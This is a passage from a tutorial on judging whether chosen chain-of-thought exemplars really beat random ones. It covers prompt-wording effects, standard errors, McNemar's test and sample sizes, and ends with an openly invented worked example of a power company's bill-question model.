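One random set is too few for comparison, because it may be unusually good or bad. If the chosen set is no better than a random one, it still has a one in six chance of beating all five of five random sets. It takes 19 random sets to bring that chance down to 5%.

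The order of the exemplars can also raise the chosen set's score, as it did with the exemplars that Shum and colleagues learned for GSM8K. If the order is part of the method, the test should keep it. Otherwise, the fair score is an average over a few orders.

### Why the wording has to stay fixed

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of exemplars. Fu and colleagues listed the changes that raised their score on 200 GSM8K validation questions with greedy decoding, in the order they made them:

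| Prompt | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written exemplars | 43.5 | – |
| Add "Let's think step by step" | 48.5 | +5.0 |
| Switch to long-chain exemplars | 54.0 | +5.5 |
| Change "Q:" to "Question:" | 58.0 | +4.0 |

The exemplars account for 5.5 of the 14.5 points, and the two wording changes account for the other 9. Fu and colleagues say that more than half of the improvement comes from long-chain exemplars and their voting rule. That is true of their results with voting (10 of 15.5 points) but not of these results. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the exemplars with all 14.5 points.

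Other studies disagree about how much a prompt's wording and formatting matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that formatting alone could change LLaMA-2-13B's few-shot accuracy by up to 76 points. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a prompt's clauses shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings, but replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3. Messing (2026) tested four wordings on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and measured accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%.

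Even 1.4 points is as large as many of the gains from choosing exemplars. Messing also points out that adding questions doesn't reduce this error, because every question in the test uses the same prompt wording. Using one wording for all prompts removes most of the problem, but a set of exemplars may still happen to suit that wording. Repeating the final comparison with a second wording is a good check for this.

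The extraction rule needs checking too, since a faulty one can favor few-shot prompts. Before the full run, someone should grade about 50 outputs from each prompt by hand and compare those grades with the program's.

### Sampling error

A score on 200 questions is an estimate of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar ones. Someone choosing exemplars for future use cares about accuracy on the wider population, so they need to know how far off the estimate could be.

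Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions as

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 55% accuracy on 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or 3.5 points. At the same accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, it is 1.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 55% on 200 questions is consistent with a true accuracy from 48% to 62%.

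When two prompts are tested on different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √2 times that of a single score, or about 5 points with 200 questions each. Prompts are usually tested on the same questions, and the model tends to get the same ones right with either prompt, so comparing the results question by question gives a more precise estimate of the gap.

### Comparing two prompts question by question

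Suppose two prompts answer the same 200 questions. Prompt A alone is right on 24 and prompt B alone on 14, so A leads by 10 questions, or 5 percentage points. The other 162 questions, which both got right or both got wrong, don't help decide which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 38 questions that only one got right would be equally likely to favor A or B.

McNemar's test measures how unlikely the observed split would then be. With *b* and *c* as the two counts, the statistic is

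χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 14)² / 38 = 100 / 38 = 2.63.

The p-value is about 0.10, so two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. Significance at the conventional 0.05 level requires a statistic of at least 3.84. The standard error of the gap is about 3.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from −1 to +11 points.

The result depends on both the gap and how often the prompts disagree. If A alone had been right on 15 questions and B alone on 5, the gap would still be 5 points, but the statistic would be 100 / 20 = 5, with a p-value of 0.025.

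When there are few disagreements, the usual advice is to use an exact version of the test, based on the binomial distribution. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this version too cautious and recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. In the example, the exact value is 0.143 and the mid-p value is 0.108, close to the simple formula's. The mid-p test's false alarm rate stayed at or below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios with no real difference.

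### How many questions a test needs

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ at the 0.05 threshold, the number of questions is roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²,

where *d* is the share of questions on which the prompts disagree. (This form of the formula is for one answer per question.) If they disagree on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 630 questions, a 3-point gap 1,740 and a 2-point gap 3,900. With 200 questions and the 19% disagreement in the example, a test can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points, which is more than most selection methods gain over random exemplars.

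Small validation sets are especially risky when there are many candidates. Suppose ten sets of exemplars are equally good, and any two disagree on 19% of 200 questions. The best of the ten will beat the average by about 3.4 points through luck alone. The winner therefore needs a fresh test set, where the lucky part of its lead should disappear.

Asking each question several times helps only in some cases. Messing found that asking each MMLU question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls on more questions and then on more wordings. But *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends averaging repeated answers, because in paired comparisons most of the noise typically comes from variation among the model's answers to the same question.

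The two findings are compatible because a new question reduces both kinds of noise, while a repeated one reduces only the noise in the model's answers. Calls are therefore better used on new questions until those run out. After that, repeats can help a lot. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The calculation has to use each question's average score, because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent.

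### Applying this to published gaps

Papers rarely report how often two prompts disagreed, but Wang gives a rule for estimating the standard error of a paired gap without that figure. For many benchmarks, this error is about the same as the standard error of one of the scores. Wang derived the rule from pairs of different models, so it may not hold for two prompts on one model.

The error counts that Cheng and colleagues published for Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K can be used to check the shortcut. The model failed 92 problems only with the zero-shot prompt and 91 only with the few-shot prompt. The standard error of the gap is therefore √183 / 1,319, or 1.03 points, compared with 0.95 from the shortcut. McNemar's statistic is 1 / 183, so there is no evidence of a difference between the prompts. These counts also suggest that a gap on GSM8K has to reach about 2 points to be convincing for a model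 at this level.

The table applies the shortcut to four gaps described earlier. All four are in accuracy on GSM8K.

| Comparison | Questions | Gap | Approximate standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains over random, code-davinci-002 test (Fu and colleagues) | 1,319 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Long chains over random, validation (Fu and colleagues) | 200 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
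| Automate-CoT over clustering, gpt-3.5-turbo (Shum and colleagues) | 1,319 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Auto-CoT over hand-written, text-davinci-002 (Zhang and colleagues) | 1,319 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Only the gap in the top row is clearly larger than sampling error. The validation gap is almost the same size, but it would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two prompts disagreed on 36 questions or fewer, and the shortcut gives an estimate of about 50. Most of the comparisons that Fu and colleagues used to separate step count from prompt length use this kind of validation set, so they are suggestive at best.

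Even in the top row, the standard error accounts for chance in which questions were in the test, but not in which exemplars were in the random set. If the random-set score comes from a single set, as it seems to, the result shows only that the long-chain set beat that particular set.

### Reporting accuracy by difficulty

A test should also report accuracy by difficulty band. The bands need to be based on something neither prompt affects, such as the number of steps in the written solutions or the model's success rate in a separate zero-shot run.

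Each difficulty band also needs enough questions to estimate accuracy precisely. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is 9 points with 30 questions in a band and 3 points with 300. For a test set of 1,000 questions, three bands are usually enough.

A useful report gives the number of questions in each band, the accuracy of each prompt, the two counts for McNemar's test, and the average answer length, which exemplars often change.

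### Warning signs

Scores alone don't show why a set of exemplars helps or hurts. Reading 20 or 30 of the questions where the prompts lead to different answers is usually more informative. The table lists common warning signs, with a likely cause and a check for each.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The gain vanishes after a fix to answer extraction | The exemplars only taught the answer format | Grade a sample from both prompts by hand |
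| Outputs contain names, numbers or steps from an exemplar | The exemplar resembles the question, and the model copies it | Rerun those questions without that exemplar |
| Many outputs contain the same mistake | An exemplar contains that mistake, even if its final answer is right | Read every reasoning chain in the prompt line by line |
| Answers to easy questions are long and more often wrong | The exemplars are much harder than the questions | Replace some of them with shorter problems |
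| Answers to hard questions are shorter than zero-shot ones | Terse exemplars cut the reasoning short | Try longer exemplars or none |
| Some outputs stop before reaching an answer | The prompt and the answer together exceed the length limit | Count the unfinished outputs and use fewer exemplars |
| Shuffling the exemplars changes the score by several points | The model is sensitive to order, or several exemplars in a row have the same answer | Average over several orders and mix the answers |
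| A large lead on validation shrinks on the test set | The chosen set was the luckiest of many | Try fewer candidates or use a larger validation set |
| Similar exemplars give an unusually high score | The pool contains near-copies of the test questions | Remove them and test again |

### An example from pool to decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A power company wants a model to answer customers' questions about their bills. It has 1,800 past questions with staff-checked solutions. It puts 600 in the pool, 200 in the validation set and 1,000 in the test set, and keeps questions that differ only in their numbers in the same set. Every prompt has the same instruction and "Question:" label, and asks for the final answer in a box. The staff grade 50 outputs from each prompt by hand and agree with the grading program on all of them.

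On the validation set, the zero-shot prompt scores 71.0%. The company tries three sets of eight exemplars. The problems with the longest solutions score 76.0%, one problem from each of eight clusters 74.5%, and a mix of short and long solutions 77.5%. It chooses the mixed set and moves on to the test set:

| Prompt | Accuracy on 1,000 test questions |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.8 |
| Five random sets | 71.6, 72.1, 72.5, 73.4, 73.9 (average 72.7) |
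| Mixed set | 74.6 |

The mixed set's lead over the zero-shot prompt fell from 6.5 points on the validation set to 3.8 on the test set. Some shrinkage was likely, because the company had picked the highest of three validation scores. The exemplars still help, as the model answers 101 test questions correctly only with the mixed set and 63 only with the zero-shot prompt. McNemar's statistic is 38² / 164 = 8.8, with a p-value of 0.003, and the 95% interval for the gain is 1.3 to 6.3 points.

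The company can't tell whether its choice of exemplars helped. The mixed set scored higher than all five random sets, but this would happen one time in six by chance, and it beat the best random set by only seven questions. It beat the median random set by 21 questions. Only one of those two sets produced a correct answer on 143 questions, which gives a p-value of 0.08 for the difference. Reliably detecting a difference in accuracy that small would take about 2,500 test questions.

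The company then sorts the test questions by the number of steps in the staff's solutions:

| Steps | Questions | Zero-shot | Middle random set | Mixed set | Only mixed set right | Only zero-shot right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 420 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 89.0 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 to 6 | 380 | 66.1 | 68.9 | 72.4 | 52 | 28 |
| 7 or more | 200 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 35 | 15 |

The gain comes entirely from questions with four or more steps. The mixed set gets six fewer of the easiest questions right than the zero-shot prompt, which could be chance (p = 0.30). But its answers to the easiest questions average 160 tokens, compared with 90 for the zero-shot prompt, and the staff find needless steps in 9 of its answers to the 20 questions that only the zero-shot prompt got right. Replacing the longest exemplar with a two-step problem might fix this, but the company would need new test questions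 to find out, because it has already looked at these.

The company decides to use the mixed set as it is. The exemplars add about 1,500 tokens to each prompt, and the company considers 38 more correct answers per 1,000 questions worth the cost. It doesn't pay anyone to search for a better set, since it has no clear evidence that its first choice beat a random one. The test took 7,800 model calls, 800 on the validation set and 7,000 on the test set. When the company switches to a new model, it will run the zero-shot prompt first and drop the exemplars if they no longer help.
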